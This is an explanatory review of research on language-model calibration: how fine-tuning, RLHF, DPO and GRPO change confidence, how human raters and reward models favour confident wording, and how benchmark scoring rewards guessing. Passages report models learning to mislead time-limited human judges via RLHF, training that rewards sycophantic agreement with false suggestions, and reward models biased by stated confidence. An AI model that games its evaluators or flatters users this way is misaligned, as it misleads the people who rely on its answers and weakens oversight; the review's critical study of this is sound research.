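Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment*, carried out the training steps themselves, starting from the base model LLaMA-7B. For supervised fine-tuning, they used equal-sized samples of either Alpaca, which contains instructions and responses generated by an OpenAI model, or OpenAssistant, which contains conversations written by volunteers. They measured token confidence as the models predicted the next token of ordinary text, predicted the first token of a name in Wikipedia text, and answered MMLU questions.

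Supervised fine-tuning generally made calibration worse, while accuracy stayed roughly stable. Training on Alpaca hurt calibration more than training on OpenAssistant, and later passes through the data usually hurt it more than the first. On MMLU, the model trained on OpenAssistant was better calibrated than LLaMA-7B after one pass, but its calibration then worsened. LoRA, which updates only a small set of added weights, reduced the harm. Zhu and colleagues attribute the difference between the datasets to Alpaca's lower variety. Alpaca was built from 175 seed tasks, and its responses are more similar in meaning than OpenAssistant's.

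They then applied reinforcement learning to the Alpaca-tuned model using proximal policy optimization (PPO), an algorithm common in RLHF that raises the probability of highly scored answers while limiting the size of each update. Three passes of this training did no significant further harm to calibration. This is weaker evidence for the safety of RLHF than it may seem, because the researchers used LoRA, which had also limited the damage from fine-tuning, and the model was already badly calibrated before PPO began.

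Xie, Liu and Yao (2026), in *Know When You're Wrong*, reach almost the opposite verdict. They argue that supervised fine-tuning should produce good calibration because it minimises cross-entropy, as pre-training does, while reinforcement learning should produce overconfidence. A small example shows why. Suppose answer A is right in 70% of cases that the model cannot tell apart, and answer B in the other 30%. A model that answers A with probability $q$ earns an expected reward of

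$$0.7q + 0.3(1-q) = 0.3 + 0.4q$$

The reward is highest at $q = 1$, while cross-entropy loss on the same cases is lowest at $q = 0.7$. Training on reward alone therefore favours certainty, even though A is wrong in 30% of cases. Developers often add a penalty for moving too far from the starting model, which can stop the model before it reaches certainty. Xie and colleagues make a related argument about direct preference optimization, whose loss depends on how much more the model has come to favour the chosen answer over the rejected one, not on how often each is right.

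To test the theory, they trained three copies of Qwen3-4B-Instruct for 1,600 steps each on seven tasks. They used supervised fine-tuning for one copy, direct preference optimization for another, and group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning that compares several sampled answers to the same question, for the third. They did not train a model with PPO, so their claim about PPO rests on the theory. For classification tasks, they measured confidence as the probability of the chosen label relative to the other labels. For mathematics and trivia, they asked the model to judge its own answer and measured the probability of "Yes" relative to "No".

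| Qwen3-4B-Instruct, average of seven tasks | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before further training | 78.2% | 0.163 | 0.806 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 82.0% | 0.034 | 0.879 |
| GRPO | 80.6% | 0.135 | 0.809 |
| Direct preference optimization | 81.3% | 0.117 | 0.785 |

Supervised fine-tuning improved both calibration and discrimination. The abstract says GRPO and direct preference optimization "degraded confidence reliability", but ECE fell under both methods, and only AUROC under direct preference optimization got worse. Xie and colleagues attribute the lower ECE under GRPO to higher accuracy, which narrows the gap between confidence and accuracy without changing how the model sets its confidence.

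Their explanation fits BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions. Average confidence started at 99%, so it could hardly rise, and accuracy improved from 84% to 88%. The explanation does not fit trivia without supporting documents, where accuracy stayed at 54% but average confidence fell from 72% to 50% under GRPO. That makes $\Delta$, the change in confidence minus the change in accuracy, about −23 points. After GRPO, confidence in individual trivia answers was close to all-or-nothing. The probability of "Yes" was practically zero for the 40% of answers with the lowest confidence, though between 14% and 30% of them were right, and practically one for the 40% with the highest confidence, though only between 79% and 96% of them were right. So although average confidence was close to accuracy, most of the individual figures were too extreme.

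The study's design favours supervised fine-tuning in two ways. First, the fine-tuning data came from the training portions of the same seven benchmarks and included answers correctly labelled as right or wrong, so the model practised the task it was tested on. Second, in direct preference optimization, the rejected answer for mathematics and trivia was an empty string, so the model learned to prefer giving an answer to giving none, but did not practise telling right answers from wrong ones.

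*Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (2026) reports a similar contrast. Supervised fine-tuning reduced ECE to about 7% on a set of common-sense questions and about 4% on a content-moderation task, and it also improved calibration on data unlike the training examples. GRPO was about 3% more accurate on average than supervised fine-tuning but improved calibration little or not at all. Most of its confidence values stayed near 1, as they had been before training.

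### Why the studies disagree

Two other studies each follow one model from its base version through later training. Nakkiran and colleagues found that Mistral-7B remained calibrated after supervised fine-tuning but not after direct preference optimization. Huang and colleagues tested Tülu 3, a family built on Llama 3.1 8B whose developers released the model after each training step. Confident errors rose from 63 in the base model to 258 after supervised fine-tuning and 621 after direct preference optimization, then rose again during reinforcement learning on checkable answers.

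Those counts alone overstate the problem, because confident correct answers became more common too. The study's figures imply that, of the answers with at least 95% confidence, 4% were wrong in the base model, 8% after supervised fine-tuning and 12% after direct preference optimization. In a calibrated model the share would be at most 5%, so only the base model meets that standard.

| Study | Starting model | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference training or reinforcement learning |
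|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | LLaMA-7B, base | Worse | PPO: no significant further change |
| Nakkiran and colleagues | Mistral-7B, base | Still well calibrated | Direct preference optimization: much worse |
| Huang and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B, base | More confident errors | Direct preference optimization: more again |
| Xie and colleagues | Qwen3-4B-Instruct | Much better | GRPO and direct preference optimization: slightly better ECE |

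Much of the conflict comes from the models' starting points. LLaMA-7B was a reasonably well-calibrated base model, so fine-tuning could easily make its calibration worse. Qwen3-4B-Instruct had already gone through reinforcement learning, and on several tasks its confidence was near 100% for almost every answer, so its calibration had far more room to improve than to get worse. Xie and colleagues show that supervised fine-tuning can repair a chat model's calibration. But they never tested the Qwen model from before reinforcement learning, so they do not show that supervised fine-tuning leaves a base model unharmed, or that reinforcement learning caused the poor calibration they started with.

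The training data matter as well. Minimising cross-entropy calibrates a model to the examples it learns from. If these resemble the test questions, as they did for Xie and colleagues, calibration improves on the test questions too. Zhu and colleagues, by contrast, trained on a small set of general instructions and tested on encyclopedia text and exam questions. Repeated passes over a small set also let a model memorise the responses and assign them probabilities near 1, and it can then be similarly confident on questions it has never seen. *Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026), a broader test covering 216 combinations of model, dataset and confidence measure, supports the view that supervised fine-tuning has no fixed effect on calibration. It reports that calibration can change considerably after a single pass through the data and differs between training runs that vary only in their random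 seed.

The choice of measure can also reverse a result. In another line of models that Huang and colleagues tested, confident errors fell from 186 in the base version of Mistral-7B to 13 after supervised fine-tuning, then rose to 655 after direct preference optimization. The fine-tuned version answered in full sentences, where words such as "the" and "is" had several plausible alternatives, and this lowered the average probability below 95%. Huang and colleagues argue that the model had nevertheless become more certain, because its first-token probabilities were more concentrated. But the first token of a full sentence is often not part of the answer, so this measure has a similar weakness. Tülu 3 is the better test because its answers stayed at about three tokens throughout.

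For models that reason before answering, the result also depends on when confidence is measured. *Post-Training Shifts Confidence* (2026) compares several methods applied to the same Qwen model. Supervised fine-tuning gave the most useful confidence during reasoning, for deciding when to stop early, while reinforcement learning gave the most useful confidence over completed solutions, for choosing which to trust. Both findings concern discrimination, or how well confidence separates correct answers from incorrect ones, so the models could still be overconfident overall.

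The studies that start from base models give consistent evidence that direct preference optimization harms calibration, and mixed evidence about supervised fine-tuning. They provide much less evidence about PPO, since only Zhu and colleagues trained a model with it, and they used a mild form. Other work looks for the source of overconfidence one step earlier, in reward models that give confident answers higher scores.

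### Training on facts the model does not know

Supervised fine-tuning can also teach a model to invent facts, because the people who write the example answers may know facts that were missing from the pre-training data. Suppose an example asks for the birthday of someone missing from that data and answers with a date. The model lowers its loss by giving that date a higher probability. It can do this by memorising the date, which helps only with that person. It can also learn to answer birthday questions about unfamiliar names with a precise date in a firm sentence, which lowers the loss on all such examples. This pattern carries over to new names, where it produces invented dates.

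In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024), Gekhman, Yona and colleagues tested whether fine-tuning models on new facts makes them hallucinate more. According to the summary in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025), models hallucinated more as the share of new knowledge in the fine-tuning data increased.

Later studies suggest why. Kang and colleagues (2024) found that when a fine-tuned model meets a question it cannot answer, it imitates the responses given in the fine-tuning data to examples it did not know. If those responses are all firm answers, the model learns to answer firmly when it lacks knowledge. This suggests a remedy, which is to use "I don't know" as the response to examples the model cannot answer, rather than to examples picked at random.

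A model that gives more false answers can remain equally well calibrated if its confidence falls along with its accuracy, but Sun and colleagues (2025) found a reason to doubt that it does. After a model learned new facts, the probability it gave to the words in the learned answers rose significantly even in unrelated contexts, so the training raised token confidence where it had taught the model nothing. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* notes that earlier studies focused on questions answered from memory and mixed different types of knowledge during training, so it is unclear how far the effect extends to other tasks.

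This mechanism may also explain part of the conflict over supervised fine-tuning. For mathematics and trivia, Xie and colleagues had the Qwen model generate its own training answers and kept the correct ones, so the training mostly reinforced what the model could already produce. Accuracy on the mathematics problems rose from 92.5% to 94.6% when they trained on the model's own solutions, but fell to 83.1% when they used the original solutions instead. Alpaca's responses came from a larger model than LLaMA-7B and may well have contained facts that LLaMA-7B did not know. Zhu and colleagues did not test for this, and their explanation, a lack of variety, could also be right.

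### Asking a chat model how sure it is

If tuning distorts token confidence, a user might do better by asking the model to state its confidence as a number. *Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) compared stated and token confidence in ChatGPT, GPT-4, Claude and other models trained with RLHF. On three sets of questions, covering trivia, science and common misconceptions, stated confidence was typically better calibrated, often with half the ECE.

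Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues (2026) found that tuning makes stated confidence less well calibrated. When models gave their confidence as a percentage, the average ECE was 0.39 for base models, 0.55 for tuned models with a plain prompt and 0.61 for tuned models with the chat template. For verbal grades, it was 0.34, 0.45 and 0.50. The tuned version was worse than the base version for every model on both measures, as it was for token confidence.

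The two findings can both be true because Tian and colleagues compare two signals from the same tuned model, while Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues compare the same signal before and after tuning. Suppose tuning raises the ECE of token confidence from 0.05 to 0.40 and that of stated confidence from 0.10 to 0.20. Using stated confidence instead of token confidence then halves the tuned model's ECE, although tuning has made both signals worse.

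Studies disagree on whether a chat model's stated percentages or its token confidence is better calibrated. In the six open models, the ECE was 0.61 for percentages and 0.22 for token confidence, while the 2023 result ranked them the other way. But the models and types of question were different, and the way Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues asked for percentages may have raised the first figure. They asked for one on all four options, including those the model would have rejected, and presented each option as the assistant's own answer. Only a quarter of those answers are right, so a model that replied "86%" every time would score 0.61. A test that asks only about the answer a model has chosen could give a much lower figure.

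The base models' results also show that tuning is not the only cause of inaccurate stated confidence. Their token confidence was good, with an average ECE of 0.06, but their stated percentages were already off by 0.39, nearly two-thirds of the error in the finished chat models. Part of that error may arise because base models have little practice answering such requests. Still, pre-training gives a model well-calibrated probabilities for its answers without teaching it to report them as numbers, and tuning made these six models' reports even less accurate.

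## How human preferences and reward models favour confident wording

Preference training uses judges' choices between answers. If those choices depend partly on tone, a model can earn higher reward by sounding more confident, even when its answers are no better. The size of the effect depends on how much judges favour a confident tone and how strongly training optimises for their preferences.

### From paired choices to a reward

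For two answers to the same prompt $x$, call the one the judge chose $y_c$ and the rejected one $y_r$. The reward model $R$ learns from many such pairs to give each answer a single score. Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, use the standard loss:

$$L = -\mathbb{E}\,\bigl[\log \sigma\bigl(R(x,y_c) - R(x,y_r)\bigr)\bigr], \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

This is the Bradley-Terry model, in which the probability that one answer beats another depends only on the difference between their scores. Answers with equal scores each win half the time. An answer that scores one point higher wins 73% of the time, and one that scores three points higher wins 95% of the time.

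Suppose judges see many pairs such as "The capital of Palau is Ngerulmud" and "I think the capital of Palau is Ngerulmud", and choose the unhedged version 73% of the time. The reward model with the lowest loss then scores unhedged wording one point higher. The loss has no separate term for truth. A false answer gets a low score only if judges tend to reject answers like it, so an error they usually miss doesn't lower the score.

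### What one extra point does to a model's wording

Developers next train the language model $\pi$ to write answers with high rewards. They subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, because a reward model is less reliable on text unlike its training pairs. The objective is

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

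The KL divergence is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ over the new model's answers. It is zero if the two models are identical and positive otherwise, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Now define

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Substituting this into the objective turns it into $-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*) + \beta\log Z(x)$. The second term does not depend on $\pi$, so the objective is highest when $\pi = \pi^*$.

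If a model words 30% of its answers confidently and confident wording earns one extra point of reward, then at $\beta = 0.5$ the weight on confident wording becomes $0.3 \times e^{2} = 2.22$, while the weight on other wording stays at 0.70. The share of confidently worded answers rises to $2.22/2.92$, or about 76%. The calculation is the same for right and wrong answers because the extra point depends only on the wording.

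Training makes confident wording a less reliable sign that an answer is right. Suppose a model gets half of its questions right, and uses confident wording for 50% of its right answers and 10% of its wrong ones. The extra point multiplies the odds of confident wording by 7.4 in both groups, which raises the shares to 88% and 45%. Before training, one in six confident answers was wrong. Afterwards, one in three is wrong, although the answers themselves have not changed.

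A weaker penalty makes the shift larger. In the original example, the share of confident answers rises from 30% to only 54% at $\beta = 1$, but to over 99.9% at $\beta = 0.1$. The judges in that example chose the other wording 27% of the time, yet at $\beta = 0.1$ the model almost never uses it. Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, call this loss of minority preferences "preference collapse". They argue that it carries over to questions with a correct answer, where the model becomes overconfident in a single option. If so, preference training can raise token confidence as well as change the wording.

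The formula describes the best model under the objective, but real training may stop well short of it. Direct preference optimization rearranges the same formula to express the reward as $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$, plus a term that is equal for both answers in a pair and cancels out. Any bias in the judges' choices then affects the language model directly.

### How human judges respond to tone

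For *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) asked crowdworkers to assess news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, most of them written by language models. One group checked 900 texts for ten kinds of error, and another rated the texts' overall quality from 1 to 5. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the quality score most, and factual errors lowered it much less. Admitting ignorance may therefore lower a response's rating more than making something up, though the study did not separate admissions of ignorance from other refusals.

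In a second experiment, Hosking and his co-authors added hidden instructions telling the models to write either cautiously or authoritatively. Crowdworkers again looked for errors and were told to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. The researchers also carefully checked a sample themselves.

| Hidden instruction | Texts in which crowdworkers marked a factual error | Texts in which the researchers found one |
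|---|---|---|
| Be cautious and uncertain | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Be authoritative and persuasive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowdworkers ranked the three groups in exactly the wrong order, marking the fewest errors in the authoritative texts, which had the most. The researchers' figures come from about 60 texts per instruction, so each rests on no more than about 15 errors. The cautious texts also tended to be shorter, so they made fewer claims that could be wrong. Still, the gap of 22 percentage points for the authoritative texts, against 5 for the cautious ones, is strong evidence that an assertive tone makes people miss errors even when they are looking for them.

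The evidence that tone itself raises quality ratings is weaker. Ratings of assertiveness and quality correlated at 0.68, but the assertiveness question asked how "assertive and persuasive" a text was, and a good answer tends to be persuasive. The cautious instruction also told the model to write as if it were unfamiliar with the topic, which changed the content. When asked how to make sloe gin, one model replied that it didn't know much about that and described how to make ordinary gin. A rater could mark this answer down for being unhelpful, whatever its tone.

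*Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) examines the preference data behind an open reward model. The data came from four collections, including OpenAI's comparisons of summaries, Anthropic's "Helpful and Harmless" set and one synthetic set. Hedges appeared in 5.02% of rejected texts and 4.47% of chosen ones. Expressions of certainty, such as "I'm certain", were also slightly more common in rejected texts, at 2.95% against 2.72%. In direct comparisons, judges chose hedged text 9% less often than plain text and 8% less often than text with expressions of certainty.

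These judges favoured plain statements and did not reward emphatic certainty. Plain statements count as confident wording here because readers tend to take an unhedged answer as a sign that the model is sure. The preference was small. If "9% less often" means that hedged text won 45.5% of its contests with plain text, the difference in reward is 0.18 points. By the formula, that difference would raise the share of unhedged answers from 30% to 38% at $\beta = 0.5$, but to 72% at $\beta = 0.1$. A slight bias among judges could therefore change a model's style substantially if the penalty is weak enough.

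The preference data do not show that hedges caused the rejections. When Zhou and her co-authors prompted nine chat models to say how certain they were of their answers to exam questions, the hedged answers were right 32% of the time and the answers that expressed certainty were right 53% of the time. A judge who ignored tone and always chose the better answer would therefore also reject hedged answers more often.

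### AI judges mark down hedged answers

A cleaner test adds a hedge to an answer without changing its claims. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) runs this test on language models acting as judges, which developers increasingly use in place of people. GPT-4o added either hedges or expressions of certainty to existing answers, and human annotators checked the results. In the first task, the judge decided whether a model's answer was correct, given the question and a reference answer. In the second, it picked the correct answer from a pair. The table covers correct answers written by GPT-4 in the first task and all pairs in the second.

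| Judge | Accepts correct answer: plain | Accepts correct answer: hedged | Picks correct answer: both plain | Picks correct answer: only the correct one hedged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 92.7% | 73.7% | 93.3% | 88.3% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 86.5% | 88.5% | 92.9% | 86.3% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 82.6% | 77.4% | 77.3% | 58.0% |
| Llama 3 70B | 94.8% | 91.8% | 88.5% | 72.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 95.0% | 47.8% | 77.0% | 46.8% |

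GPT-4-turbo seems unbiased in the first task but not in the second, where judges pick the correct answer from a pair. Preference training also uses pairs. When one answer was hedged, every judge became less accurate, by between 5 and 30 points. Expressions of certainty also lowered accuracy, but by less. When both answers were hedged, accuracy changed little, which suggests that judges penalised a hedged answer mainly for being less certain than the other.

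The bias can reverse a comparison between models. Llama 3 70B rated a stronger GPT model's answers above a weaker one's 58.6% of the time. After the researchers added hedges to the stronger model's answers, the figure fell to 22.8%. On the Bradley-Terry scale, the hedges lowered the stronger model's relative score by about 1.6 points, more than the one point in the worked example.

Some of these penalties may be reasonable. One hedge in the data begins "I cannot provide a definitive answer, but", and a strict marker might treat that as declining to answer. The judges were models from 2023 and 2024, and the larger ones were generally less sensitive to wording. Several prompting methods tested in the paper reduced the bias but did not remove it.

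In the same study, human judges were much less sensitive to wording than the AI judges. Nine people marked 100 answers in three versions, with three people per version. Their accuracy was 87.3% for both plain answers and answers with expressions of certainty, and 87.0% for hedged ones. But they had a reference answer, so they could check the claim directly. Hosking and colleagues' crowdworkers had to look facts up themselves, and tone made a large difference to their judgements. Human bias may therefore depend on how easily judges can check an answer, whereas the AI judges were biased even when they had the reference answer.

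### Reward models give high scores to confidence

A reward model can reproduce its judges' bias, amplify it or introduce a new one. Zhou and colleagues tested this on an open reward model from OpenAssistant, trained on the preference data described above. They asked for the capital of a country and used the model to score openings such as "I think it's". Plain openings received an average score of 4.03, openings that expressed certainty 0.82, and hedged openings −1.86.

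If these scores follow the Bradley-Terry scale, a plain opening would beat a hedged one 99.7% of the time, a far stronger preference than the human judges showed. Part of the difference may be because the openings stopped before naming a capital. This made them unlike the complete texts in the training data, and reward models can give extreme scores to unfamiliar text.

Leng and colleagues took complete chosen and rejected answers from RewardBench, a standard test for reward models, and added a line stating the model's confidence on a scale from 0 to 10. They drew the number at random, from 7 to 10 for high confidence and from 0 to 3 for low. The reward models consistently gave the same answer a higher score when the stated confidence was high, whether the answer was originally chosen or rejected. When the rejected answer had the high number and the chosen answer had the low one, the reward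 models ranked the rejected answer first much more often than before.

In this experiment, the two versions differ only in the confidence line, so answer quality cannot explain the preference for high confidence. A well-designed reward model should favour high confidence on a good answer and low confidence on a bad one. Leng et al. note that preference datasets rarely include prompts that ask for confidence scores or responses that contain them, so the models probably did not learn this preference from direct examples. It may come from a general preference for confident language, but the experiment does not test this.

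Most of the evidence on reward models comes from small open ones. Leng and colleagues' main examples are ArmoRM, which has 8 billion parameters, and Tulu 2, a 7-billion-parameter model that was trained with direct preference optimization and also works as a reward model. The leading laboratories keep their reward models private and may use better-trained judges or correct for tone, so the size of any bias in their systems is unknown.

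### Models after preference training

Zhou and colleagues compared three OpenAI models, which they label as base, supervised fine-tuned and RLHF-trained versions of GPT-3, as well as base and chat versions of Llama 2. When prompted to express their certainty, the models without RLHF used more hedges than expressions of certainty, while the RLHF models used more expressions of certainty than hedges. This is odd if human judges slightly disfavour expressions of certainty. Reward models may explain the difference, since the OpenAssistant reward model scored expressions of certainty far above hedges. But that reward model was not used to train either family, and the developers may have changed other things between versions.

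Hosking and colleagues offer similar evidence from finished models. They compared Llama 2 13B, which Meta trained with RLHF, with Cohere's Command 52B, which was not trained with the same kind of reinforcement learning. At the same quality rating, Llama 2 sounded more assertive. They call this result preliminary because the models also differ in size, data and developer. The comparison also shows that a model can get good quality ratings without sounding as assertive as Llama 2.

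Leng and colleagues ran a more controlled experiment. They trained two copies of a fine-tuned Llama 3 8B with PPO, using the same reward model and the same 20,480 ordinary prompts. For one copy, they added a request for a confidence score to a quarter of the single-turn prompts, so that the reward model could score the stated numbers.

| ECE of stated confidence, direct answers | Before PPO | After PPO | After PPO with confidence requests |
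|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 0.861 | 0.884 | 0.895 |
| Science questions (SciQ) | 0.093 | 0.068 | 0.096 |
| Common sense (CommonsenseQA) | 0.208 | 0.173 | 0.222 |
| Common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 0.461 | 0.425 | 0.548 |
| Counting objects | 0.505 | 0.508 | 0.497 |
| Professional knowledge (MMLU) | 0.431 | 0.408 | 0.495 |

After ordinary PPO, this model's ECE fell on four of the six tests, and on five of six when the model reasoned before answering. In a Mistral 7B model, ECE for direct answers rose on five of six tests, though by less than two points each time. The paper says that ordinary PPO worsened calibration, but these results do not support a general claim that it makes stated confidence less accurate.

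The version with confidence requests gives much clearer evidence of harm. On TruthfulQA, accuracy rose from 41.1% to 44.1% after this training. If the model was overconfident at every confidence level, its average confidence equals its accuracy plus its ECE, so average confidence rose from about 87% to 99%. That makes $\Delta$, the rise in confidence minus the rise in accuracy, about 9 points. Under ordinary PPO, confidence rose only to about 89% while accuracy rose to 46.5%, so $\Delta$ was about −4 points. On CommonsenseQA, the version with confidence requests had an AUROC of 0.51, so its confidence scores hardly separated right answers from wrong ones.

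The two copies shared a reward model, so the comparison suggests that rewarding stated confidence directly causes the harm. Replacing the reward model with a corrected one lowered expected calibration error (ECE) on nearly all the tests, which supports this explanation. Ordinary PPO could do less harm because the starting model was already about 87% confident on TruthfulQA and 93% confident on CommonsenseQA.

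The same experiment is also evidence that preference training can reduce falsehoods. On TruthfulQA, ordinary PPO raised Llama 3's accuracy by 5.4 points and Mistral's by 1.2. However, it lowered Llama 3's accuracy by 0.6 points when the model reasoned before answering.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, trained models on questions about long passages and on programming tasks, then asked people to judge the answers in a limited time. After RLHF, the answers convinced people more often but were not more often correct. The rate at which people accepted wrong answers rose by 24% on the reading task and 18% on the programming task. Answers can mislead people through selective evidence or code that is hard to check, as well as through a confident tone, so the study shows a broader problem than a bias against hedges.

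### Rewarding agreement with the user

Judges may also favour answers that agree with them. Hosking and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Sharma and others, which found that training on preferences can make models more sycophantic and less truthful. If a model learns to agree with a user's false belief, its confidence might also become less reliable.

Sahoo (2026), in *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning*, tested this by training Qwen3-8B with GRPO on 3,000 trivia questions. Each prompt suggested a wrong answer. A hand-written rule gave the model +1 for agreeing with the suggestion, −1 for disagreeing and +0.2 for a neutral reply, plus up to 0.5 for words such as "certainly" and "definitely". Sahoo also trained a comparison copy on the correct answers with supervised fine-tuning, then measured the token confidence of the original model and both trained copies on 1,000 multiple-choice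 questions from MMLU.

| Qwen3-8B | ECE | 95% interval | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before further training | 0.097 | 0.075 to 0.126 | 55.6% |
| Fine-tuned on correct answers | 0.099 | 0.081 to 0.130 | 53.9% |
| Rewarded for agreement | 0.103 | 0.082 to 0.135 | 54.9% |

The "collapse" in the title is a rise of 0.6 percentage points from the original model. Neither this rise ($p = 0.38$) nor the difference from the fine-tuned copy ($p = 0.41$) is statistically significant. If the reward had no effect on calibration, chance alone would produce gaps this large about 40% of the time. Sahoo acknowledges the lack of significance but still describes the result as consistent evidence of worse calibration. Sahoo also reports that the agreeable model still had some error after a correction fitted to known answers. Its corrected ECE was 0.042, higher than the fine-tuned copy's 0.037 but lower than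 the original model's 0.060.

This result leaves open whether sycophancy harms calibration. Sahoo estimates that detecting a difference this small would take 5,000 to 10,000 questions. The training may also have had little effect, since the original model corrected the false suggestion in two of three sampled prompts and the training loss changed only slightly. The reward depended on agreement and wording, but the test measured probabilities on answer letters, with no user suggesting a wrong answer. A better test would check whether the model's confidence in a false claim rises when a user endorses it. The experiment does suggest that a short run of training for agreement need not raise ECE by anything near the 13-point average that Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found between base and tuned models.

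### Do raters penalise doubt?

*The Polite Liar* (DeVilling, 2025) makes the broadest version of the argument, claiming that human raters penalise answers that admit uncertainty and that RLHF therefore teaches models to sound knowledgeable whether or not they are. It draws on the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's distinction between a liar, who knows the truth and hides it, and a bullshitter, who does not care what is true. One of its examples is a chatbot that gives the exact time in Tokyo, then admits when challenged that it has no access to real-time data.

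The paper is conceptual and adds no data. It cites Stiennon and colleagues' 2020 work on learning to summarise from human feedback to support its claim that raters often prefer a confident, slightly wrong answer to an accurate, hedged one. That work concerns the quality of summaries, so it only weakly supports a claim about hedged answers to factual questions. The Tokyo example shows that a chat model can invent a fact, but it cannot show which stage of training caused this.

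The data support only a mild version of the claim that raters prefer confident wording. Zhou and colleagues found a small bias against hedges in preference data, and the hedged texts may have been worse in other ways. Hosking and colleagues found that raters miss errors in assertive text, which would reward confident mistakes even if raters didn't mind hedging. Human judges who had a reference answer barely penalised hedges.

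DeVilling goes further, writing that under RLHF "truth carries no gradient", meaning that training does not push a model towards accuracy. Hosking and colleagues' regression contradicts this, because factual errors did lower quality scores, though less than refusals did. The gains on TruthfulQA also count against the claim.

DeVilling points out that a model with well-calibrated token confidence can still phrase every answer with the same certainty. Preference training could cause this by changing only the wording, and a test of token confidence such as Sahoo's would not detect it.

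Instructions may also change what raters reward. When Hosking and colleagues asked people to look for specific errors before scoring quality, those errors affected the scores more than they did when people rated quality alone. Zhou and colleagues propose training annotators to recognise their bias against uncertainty, but did not test this. A direct test would ask one group of raters to reward hedges on doubtful answers and plain wording on reliable ones, give another group the usual instructions, and train a copy of the same model on each group's ratings.

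## How benchmarks reward guessing over admitting uncertainty

Most benchmarks check only whether an answer is right. This avoids the raters' bias towards assertive wording, but a wrong answer and "I don't know" both score zero. Kalai and colleagues argue that this scoring helps explain why hallucinations, which begin in pre-training, survive the later stages of training. If two models have learned the same facts, one that guesses when unsure will score higher than one that answers "I don't know".

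### Why a guess beats "I don't know"

Kalai and colleagues call a grader binary if it scores every response 0 or 1, with at least one response scoring 1 and every abstention scoring 0. If a model assigns a response a probability $p$ of being right, the response's expected score under a binary grader is $p$, while an abstention scores 0. At least one response must have a $p$ above 0, so giving the most probable response always has a higher expected score than abstaining. This holds even for an unknown birthday, where a guess has a 1 in 365 chance of being right.

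Guessing can produce many errors. If a model knows 600 of the answers on a 1,000-question test and has a 20% chance of guessing each of the others correctly, guessing on all 400 would add an average of 80 correct answers and 320 errors.

| Policy | Right | Wrong | Accuracy | Score if each error costs one point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guess when unsure | 680 | 320 | 68% | 360 |
| Abstain when unsure | 600 | 0 | 60% | 600 |

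Guessing raises accuracy by 8 percentage points but adds 320 errors, four for every extra right answer. If each error loses a point, guessing scores lower than admitting uncertainty.

The argument is about whether a model should answer, and has little bearing on how confident it should sound. The best guess is the most likely answer, however low its probability, so a model can give it with a token confidence of only 20%. If the grader scores only the answer, the model can also add "this is a guess" without losing marks. Binary scoring therefore explains false answers better than false confidence. In practice, a hedge may still lose marks, because language models grade some benchmarks and, as the previous section described, AI judges often reject correct answers that contain hedges.

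### How a penalty sets the threshold for answering

Suppose a right answer earns one point, an abstention earns nothing and a wrong answer loses $k$ points. An answer with a probability $p$ of being right has an expected score of $p - k(1-p)$. To make answering worthwhile only above some confidence $t$, the examiner sets $k = t/(1-t)$:

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t} > 0 \iff p(1-t) > (1-p)\,t \iff p > t$$

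A threshold of 50% requires a penalty of 1, 75% a penalty of 3, and 90% a penalty of 9. The 2025 preprint misprints the second penalty as 2, which would put the threshold at 67%. At $t = 0$ there is no penalty, as in ordinary right-or-wrong scoring. In the example of 1,000 questions, each guess has a 20% chance of being right, so the two policies tie at a penalty of $0.2/0.8 = 0.25$. The guesser gains 80 points from right answers and loses $320 \times 0.25 = 80$ for wrong ones.

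Exams for people have long used such penalties. Kalai and colleagues list several Indian entrance exams, the American Mathematics Competitions and earlier versions of the SAT. Hallucination researchers have used them too, usually in specialised tests and without telling the model how large the penalty is. Kalai and colleagues want benchmark designers to state the threshold in each question's instructions in the mainstream benchmarks that developers already use.

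Stating the threshold matters because no single policy is best under every penalty. Suppose the model has a 60% chance of answering correctly on 200 of the 400 doubtful questions in the example, and a 20% chance on the other 200.

| Policy | Right | Wrong | Score, no penalty | Score, penalty 1 | Score, penalty 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer everything | 760 | 240 | **760** | 520 | 40 |
| Answer if at least 60% sure | 720 | 80 | 720 | **640** | 480 |
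| Answer only if certain | 600 | 0 | 600 | 600 | **600** |

Each policy scores best under only one rule. A model can switch policies if it is given the rule. Otherwise, its ranking depends partly on whether its usual level of caution happens to suit the benchmark's penalty for wrong answers.

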